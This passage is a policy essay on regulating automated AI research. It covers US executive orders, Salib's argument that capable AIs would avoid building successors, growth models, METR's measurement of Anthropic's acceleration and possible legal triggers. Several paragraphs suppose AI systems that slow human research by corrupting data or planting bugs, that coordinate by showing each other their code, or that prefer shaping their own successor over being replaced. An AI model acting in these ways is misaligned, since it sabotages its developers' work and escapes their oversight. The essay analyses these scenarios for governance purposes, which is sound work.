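Developers have money and reputations to lose. A company whose AI agents attack a customer can expect cancelled contracts and lawsuits. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI, grants some merit to the idea that competition rewards safety. But that reward depends on whether outsiders can tell who caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where a product failure quickly damages its maker's reputation, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the product does. A fault that passes from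 one model to the next inside a company resembles the social media case, because customers may never learn where it began.

A company may also want to be careful but be unable to. OpenAI was slow to notice its own agent's attack on Hugging Face, and competition can keep a worried company from slowing down unless its rivals do too.

Congress could also address its own lack of knowledge. *Radical Optionality* recommends building up the government's capacity now, while nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do. In late September Representative Ro Khanna, who accused "tech lords" of using jargon to confuse legislators, announced a bill that would place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory and have them report to a new federal agency. The bill would also ban AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input, at least until the government has set up safeguards.

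Lawmakers can write some useful rules with little technical knowledge. Financial regulation has long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems, according to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. A similar law could make a named person at each developer answerable for its research agents without regulating how the company trains its models.

Faster progress would strengthen this argument in one way, because detailed rules would go out of date sooner and legislators would fall further behind. But it would also weaken the argument, because developers would be in a tighter race and have less time to act on their own reasons for care. Together these effects favour a short law that an expert agency can update, and give little support to having no law.

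### The Trump administration's position

President Trump's administration has opposed new legal duties for developers while increasingly intervening in particular cases. After the December 2025 order against state AI laws, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

By May the administration had drafted an order on testing frontier models because they were getting better at cyberattacks. The draft gave the government up to 90 days' access to a model before release, though some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, links the delay to reported calls from David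 Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. There were concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

The version Trump signed on 2 June asks, but does not require, developers to let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. It requires no licence or advance approval. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that officials decide which models are covered using classified benchmarks administered by the National Security Agency. The order focuses on advanced cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking.

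Lawyers still saw the order as a turning point. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) called it the most comprehensive AI governance step of Trump's second term. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested the order could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote while the order was still a rumour, counted voluntary testing among the milder measures, because it could give defenders time to prepare.

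By the end of June, the administration had gone well beyond voluntary testing. It used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models, and it got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Lau and colleagues, Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the conditions for approval kept changing and that nobody, not even the officials in charge, knew what they were.

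The public statements that followed were inconsistent. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 29 September he told reporters that technology companies would be "policing each other", and Johnson said the same day that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams. Five days later Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

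These events weaken the case for leaving safety to the companies, since the administration that made that case intervened when a model worried its own officials. Developers have faced government intervention anyway, without a statute setting out when to expect it.

### Would a capable AI system build its successor?

The fourth argument begins with ban supporters' fear that an AI system more capable than its makers might pursue goals the makers did not intend. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, asks what happens when the maker is also an AI system. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, whether or not it has a mind.

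He takes three premises from the standard case for AI risk:

- A system can combine any level of ability with any goal.
- Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.
- Giving a more capable system the goals one intends is very hard.

If these premises make advanced AI dangerous to people, Salib argues, they also make it dangerous to a less advanced AI.

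An AI system whose goal is to make paper clips could build a better system and copy its goal into it. But if each gets credit only for its own paper clips, the two will compete for metal. A shared score would not solve the problem, because a system can learn a goal in training that differs from the score. In an experiment Salib cites, an AI system earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys. Similarly, the first paper-clip system might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learned to value casting it. The successor would then be a failure by the first system's standard, however many paper clips it made. Even exact copies, which would need no new training, could become rivals if each valued only the metal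 it bent itself.

Whether a system would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order of the abilities | What the system would do | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk comes first | Wait until it can align a successor | Low |
| Improving itself, then recognising the risk, then aligning | Improve at first, then pause until it can align a successor | Moderate |
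| Improving itself, then aligning, then recognising the risk | Improve without a pause | High |
| Aligning comes first | Improve as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest of the three, because most people can follow the argument but only a few can advance AI research. He considers alignment the hardest, since nobody has solved it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people a chance to solve alignment first. If alignment turned out to be the easiest, AI systems would improve themselves at once, but people could probably solve alignment too.

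Competition might still push AI systems to build successors that none of them wanted. Salib replies that AI systems may cooperate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code, and that there would be few of them at first. They might even slow human researchers down by corrupting data or planting bugs.

The economist Gans (2018) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, which appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026. The paper uses a formal model to show that a paper-clip system may refrain from developing systems that are good at gaining power, because it could not be sure of controlling them and they might take the resources it needs. Salib notes that the model relies on two strong assumptions: that the system can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it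 cannot solve the alignment problem. Salib's own argument requires neither assumption.

The argument could still fail in practice, because people decide whether to build the next model. Salib concedes that people could use AI systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger. Developers already do something close to this when they choose to build a successor and have a current model write much of the code. As early as 2024, language models could explain why such work is risky for a less capable AI system, yet they do it when asked. They may have no lasting goals of their own to protect, in which case the argument does not apply to them.

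Refusing to do research would not keep a system safe either. Salib observes that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. A system that expected to be replaced might prefer a successor it had helped to shape, even imperfectly, to one that people had shaped alone. A developer could also retrain any model that refused.

If AI systems did resist, that would itself be worrying. A model that secretly corrupts training data to prevent superintelligence is sabotaging its developer's research, one of the dangers that Clymer and colleagues want safeguards against. Salib wants regulators to pay more attention to other dangers, such as hacking, deception and the use of AI to make weapons, and does not offer the argument as a reason to leave AI unregulated.

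If automated research sharply speeded up AI progress, that would suggest that AI systems were not holding back as Salib predicts. They might have no goals to protect, or people might have overridden them. The most dangerous explanation would be that they had learned to align their successors with their own goals, because the successors would then pursue those goals even where they conflicted with what people wanted.

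## Does automated AI research speed itself up?

If AI doubled the speed of a developer's research and the gain stopped there, governments would have half as long to prepare for each new model, but they could plan around the new pace. Automating AI research may then be one more improvement in research tools. If each gain instead made the next one arrive sooner, the time available to write a law, or to study a model before it helped build another, would keep shrinking. Automation would then be a threshold, and the argument for giving it a law of its own would be much stronger.

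### A simple model of the feedback

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work a developer can get from a fixed stock of chips. Its growth rate depends on research effort, E, and on how hard it has become to find new ideas:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. Researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, so twice the effort usually gives less than twice the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort. The other exponent, β (beta), measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

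While people do the research, E grows only as fast as a company can hire. Once AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more or faster AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the research.

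If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is 1.25 and each doubling of A takes about 93% as long as the one before. If β is 0.6 instead, r is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 107% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about seven and a half years when β is 0.4 and about fourteen when it is 0.6. So a small difference in β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but an r slightly above 1 does not produce an explosion within weeks, which would require λ to be far larger than β.

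Taken literally, the equation with r at 1.25 gives infinitely good software after about 15 years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that frictions in finite systems usually slow such growth long before that, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point growth would start to slow in AI research.

Estimates of r differ. In a 2025 Forethought paper on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from past improvements in AI software that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which means an r above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states a similar condition in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By its very rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if a one-point gain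 on the index makes research more than 15% more productive. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research that much more productive. A rough calculation from the last two years of progress suggests that the real effect is smaller. Naam is more pessimistic still, estimating that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

These estimates are weak because λ and β are hard to separate. Developers have added researchers, chips and better methods at the same time, so nobody has seen what happens when only one changes. The calibration also appeared before METR published its evidence on Anthropic's unreleased models.

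### The part of the work that stays slow

The equation treats research as a single activity, but AI may speed up some parts and not others. Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, describes how the parts that don't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 10 days would remain, so the project could never be more than ten times faster.

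The limit on the speedup is much lower when AI does less of the work. Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging used to make up about a third of software engineers' work. Making that third ten times faster would make the whole job only about 1.4 times faster.

Amdahl's law does not predict whether the slow part will stay slow. In the research literature, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best where something reliable, such as a proof checker or a test suite, can check the answer, and gets worse where nothing can. This pattern gives some reason to think the slow part might stay slow, because research directions are hard to check in this way, and even a perfect checker would not determine what was worth checking.

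Anthropic responds that ideas that change the whole field come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude is already good at that work. If people only set directions, and that was 5% of the original work, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 20 times. That would still be an enormous change for a regulator.

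### Whether experiments need more chips

A developer with a million brilliant automated researchers and no spare chips would have a very long queue of untested ideas.

How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same chips, a thousand times as much labour would make progress about 45 times faster. If compute were a strict bottleneck, the extra labour would achieve nothing. In Greenblatt's formula, 0.55 serves as λ when the number of chips is fixed, so fully automated research would accelerate if β were below 0.55.

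Automated researchers could get more from their chips by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and catching mistakes before an expensive run. But some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one, and finding that out takes a large experiment. During its time at Anthropic, METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. The more automated researchers depend on chips, the more a legal cap on research compute would slow AI research.

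### Four models of progress

People at the Georgetown workshop often talked past each other because they expected automation to proceed differently. Toner and colleagues describe four views of how it might proceed, which differ in their assumptions about r and about the work left to people.

| Model | What happens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, "explosion" | AI's boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times, and people's involvement falls towards zero | r stays above 1, and AI gets past each bottleneck in turn |
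| Productivity multiplier, "fizzle" | AI does more and more of the research, but capabilities level off fairly early | r is below 1 |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up coding and experiments, but people still set the overall pace | Some tasks stay beyond AI |
| Expanding pie | Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it | Progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do |

All four describe research inside a company. Workshop participants also disagreed about how soon an explosion there would affect anyone else. Some found it obvious that an AI system good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could transform manufacturing or medicine. Such a delay could give governments time to respond even after AI research was fully automated.

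In September 2026, Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences proposed a way to tell whether AI research is speeding itself up or is merely fast (*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*). It resembles the test epidemiologists use for whether an infection will spread, which is whether each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev's "reproduction number" for gains in AI research is χa/σ, where a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that reaches the next model after reviewing, testing and training, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

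The reproduction number in the simple model above equals r when people can review and use everything AI produces. If r is 1.25 but people can review and use only 60% of that output, the number is 0.75. That is below the threshold of 1, so the gains fade. A company could cross the threshold by fixing its review process, without changing its models.

In this model, rapid progress is weak evidence of self-amplification. A developer that buys many more chips can improve its models quickly without any self-amplification, and one that has just crossed the threshold may appear to be speeding up in the ordinary way. A developer can also fall back below the threshold. With Burtsev's reference settings, σ doubles by the time research is halfway to the limit of the current approach, so a reproduction number that began at 1.5 would fall to 0.75 unless the feedback grew stronger or a scientific advance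 moved the limit.

Gains also cannot compound until a finished model includes them, so longer development cycles slow the amplification. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model may work on its successor would slow it in this way, but would not bring the number below 1.

An inspector who measures companies one at a time can also miss progress that feeds on itself across the industry. Suppose two developers each have a number of 0.7 on their own and gain another 0.4 from each other's advances. That brings each to 1.1, so their combined progress sustains itself, although neither company could keep it going alone.

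### Anthropic's internal figures

Nobody has measured the reproduction number at a real company. There is evidence about parts of the process, and Anthropic's June essay reported on several besides the share of code that Claude writes.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagree. One objection is that faster coding lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and the other half was a strict bottleneck, they could have used at most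 twice as much code, so most of the extra code in an eightfold rise would be surplus.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked for basic facts about the survey, such as the wording of the question and how long people took to answer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of judging one's own productivity. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI slowed some software developers down.

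The speed-up test is more objective. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is strong evidence that Claude has overtaken people at improving a well-defined piece of research code. But Anthropic set the goal and the score in advance, and a large part of research is deciding what those should be.

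Another test measures that kind of judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, a score above 50% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The judge, also a Claude model, may also have favoured answers like its own. The rise between the two scores is more informative than either score alone, though it covers only five months.

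All of these figures are about the work that goes into a model. They leave open how much faster the models themselves are improving.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came much closer to measuring that. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on data inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. The data covered unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October.

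METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

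The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if other developers' models are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggested that the drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

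METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and that its fully autonomous contributions are still smaller, though there are some signs that this will soon change. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast.

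The estimate could be too high for two more reasons. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and success on such tasks can exaggerate how useful a model is. For example, METR's *Notes* report that when recent AI agents write code changes that pass a standard test, project maintainers would reject about half of them. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look fast by comparison. But acceleration could soon exceed METR's figure if AI takes over more of the research.

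The biggest limitation is that readers cannot check most of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the public version relies heavily on the benchmark index. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

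METR still has some credibility. It accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

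Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as large but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the company might already have been close enough to that threshold to trigger the policy's early warning.

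### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If only software progress speeds up, it has to make up for compute growing no faster than before. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate annual gains of about 3-fold from better algorithms and 3.75-fold from more and better chips, or about 1.6 and 1.9 doublings. On these figures, software would have to supply about 5.1 doublings a year, 3.2 times as many as before, to double the combined rate without faster growth in chips. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow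 for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Improving software also takes compute for experiments, not just labour. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes about 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's final estimate is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers perhaps 10 times as fast.

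This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but agreement between a rough calculation and a poll that METR barely trusts is weak confirmation. Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubling of pace does not show whether it will compound, because it is consistent with both the early stages of an explosion and a powerful tool that has almost finished delivering its gains.

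### Other explanations for the speed-up

Tadepalli disputes the assumption that compute for experiments kept growing at its earlier rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also runs many experiments to develop a new model. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have a strong incentive to give them more chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute is fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, not 80%, and that this favours laws that restrict research compute.

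The argument lowers the estimate of AI's direct contribution more than the estimate of its total contribution. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still contributed indirectly to the progress made with those chips. But chips cost money and take time to install, so a feedback loop that needs more of them in each round would be slower than one that runs on software alone, and easier for a government to see.

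A more radical alternative is that Anthropic was late to make a gain that OpenAI had already made. The blogger nostalgebraist, responding to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These use reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps each company's progress sped up once, when it applied this kind of training on a large scale. Progress in the industry's best model has not sped up twice.

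Evidence from Epoch AI fits this reading. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong signs that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models. The curve that best predicted data not used to fit it was made of two straight lines, the second steeper than the first. If AI research were speeding itself up, the line should keep getting steeper.

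However, reasoning models do not obviously explain METR's result. METR already allowed for large non-AI causes in late 2025 and attributed most of the acceleration to AI only as of October 2026. It also had evidence that outsiders have not seen. With only a year of sparse and noisy data, it is hard to tell a one-time jump from the start of sustained acceleration.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's account of its own research acceleration reports growing output from its coding agents, but more output does not show how much faster the models improved. The company also says it is "making strong progress" towards its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but that statement does not measure the acceleration either.

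Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up and did not find a significant one. In October 2026 it reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment. The share of AI-written code is not a reliable measure of speed, since AI writes most of the code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but only Anthropic appears to have sped up by much.

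The contrast became less clear in November. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The pace may have changed after the October report, since the company released several models that autumn. Or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term broadly, to mean any help that AI gives in building its successors. Such help can matter a great deal without making the overall index rise faster, for instance by only offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

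### Why both camps can absorb the same data

Toner and colleagues give examples of the two sides interpreting the same fact in opposite ways. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and thought performance would jump once the tools improved. Similarly, if AI automates a larger share of research tasks, the side that expects fast progress thinks this will speed up the automation of the rest. The other side replies that AI has done the tasks that are easy to describe and score, so rapid progress only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

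METR's report has met with both responses. To thezvi, it suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, because the pace has doubled and METR saw no bottleneck. Ball sees a reason for doubt in the words "well-specified tasks", since people usually do the specifying. The findings are consistent with both views, because the data so far would look the same whether there is no bottleneck or one that has not yet slowed progress. Google DeepMind's steady index could likewise mean that automation has little effect on the overall pace, or that the company is some months behind Anthropic.

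People who commit to a forecast beforehand can still change their minds in response to data. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, thezvi reports, and many people revised their forecasts after METR published a figure near 2. An observation that would completely refute either side is harder to find, because each side can say the decisive event will come a little later.

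Burtsev's model suggests that comparing several generations of AI models might show whether automated research speeds itself up, which the slope of a benchmark over one year cannot. For each generation, someone would have to estimate how much more productive it made research than the one before had, how much of that benefit reached the next model, and how much harder the next improvement had become. If Anthropic's pace settled at about twice the old rate, nostalgebraist's explanation would look more plausible. If the pace kept rising from model to model while research compute grew no faster than before, the increase would be hard to explain without a self-reinforcing loop.

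## What a legal limit could measure

A law on AI research automation needs a trigger, the measurable condition that brings a legal duty or limit into force. Without one, neither companies nor courts can tell when a company must report or stop. Nobody can measure an approaching intelligence explosion directly, so the law must use a proxy. The main candidates are AI's share of the work, the absence of human approval, the speed of progress, scores on research tests, compute, and how well people understand the result.

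Some researchers doubt that any of these will work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) surveyed 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Yet participants were sceptical that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". A limit on arithmetic operations, for example, is concrete, but a company can exceed it with a model that never does any research. A red line at "dangerous acceleration" would describe what people fear, but two honest inspectors could disagree about whether it had begun.

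### AI's share of the work

Along with its list of more than sixty research tasks, Epoch AI published a scale for rating how far AI has automated each one.

| Rating | AI's role in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
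| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous: little or no human involvement |

Anthropic's August 2026 figures are ratings on this scale, with Claude leading 26% of the work and at least collaborating on more than 90%. The effect of a law would therefore depend heavily on the level it used. A law that applied once AI at least collaborated on half of the work would already have covered Anthropic in August, but not one that applied only once AI led half of it.

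Only the company has the records needed for such figures, and its staff would normally do the rating, a process Epoch AI calls quite subjective. They could also change the result by dividing the work into tasks differently. If AI leads six of ten tasks and the company splits each of the other four into three, AI's share falls from 60% to 33%, or six of 18. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a fixed list of tasks, but would then have to keep it up to date.

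This trigger could take effect too early, because AI can do much of the work without greatly speeding up progress. It could also take effect too late. Epoch AI does not know which tasks AI would have to take over to start an intelligence explosion. AI systems may also skip some human tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, or make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research.

### The absence of human approval

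The Beijing red line uses this trigger, which has the advantage of not covering ordinary assistants. Most of the evidence is in a company's approval logs and its list of what agents may do without permission, and an inspector could check both fairly easily.

A company could also comply by paying someone to click "approve". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a series of steps in adopting AI and wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues explain that at step 3 people intervene only in exceptional cases. At step 4 Claude starts most of the agents itself, and people set goals for hundreds or thousands of them and watch for problems. Cherny calls the loop at step 4 "fully closed", but a company's lawyers could argue that it is not, because a person still sets the goals. The trigger might then take effect only after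 people had lost practical control, or never.

A stricter rule could count an approval only if the person might realistically have refused it. OpenAI already publishes how often its staff have to intervene in agents' work, for tasks of different lengths. But a low intervention rate could mean either that the agents are reliable or that people have stopped checking. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level at which figures like these would limit its work.

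### The speed of progress

Measuring how much AI development has sped up would track the danger more closely, since it would capture faster progress whatever form the automation took. Frontier developers have already tried to define such a speed-up in their voluntary safety policies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. The first is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" its AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation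 accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and better algorithms each normally give a developer a 3-fold gain per year, or 9-fold together. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be an agent better than human research scientists, and another would be a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt development at that level until it had worked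 out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, also had two levels. One was for AI whose use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other was for AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

A doubling of the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI treats a fivefold speed-up as a sign of full automation. A law that made each company obey its own threshold would restrict the most cautious company first.

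The developer holds nearly all the data on speed, and much depends on the baseline it chooses. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had come from factors other than AI. Suppose a company's progress rose from a rate of 1 to 1.4 for three generations of models, with little help from AI. Under a rule like Anthropic's, 1.4 becomes the baseline, and the threshold rises from 2 to 2.8. A company could therefore delay reaching the threshold by crediting more of its past gains to people.

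The measurement is also imprecise. A legal threshold of 2 would fall well inside the confidence interval around METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, so the law would have to specify how sure a regulator must be that a company is above the threshold.

### How Anthropic met its own threshold

By the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already done. Anthropic's estimates rose quickly during the autumn of 2026. It reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. After reading METR's November report, Cotra concluded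 that Anthropic had now crossed it.

Zinner traced how Anthropic's position changed in the documents for its planned share sale. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it published a report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, but it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models.

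The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's words "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast, which is an advantage when the evidence always arrives late. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its forecasts for future models were also among the material it had redacted from METR's report.

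If a law used the word "expect", a company could avoid the limit by making no forecasts and saying that it expected nothing. To prevent this, legislators would have to require forecasts, specify how companies should make them, and give a regulator access to the results.

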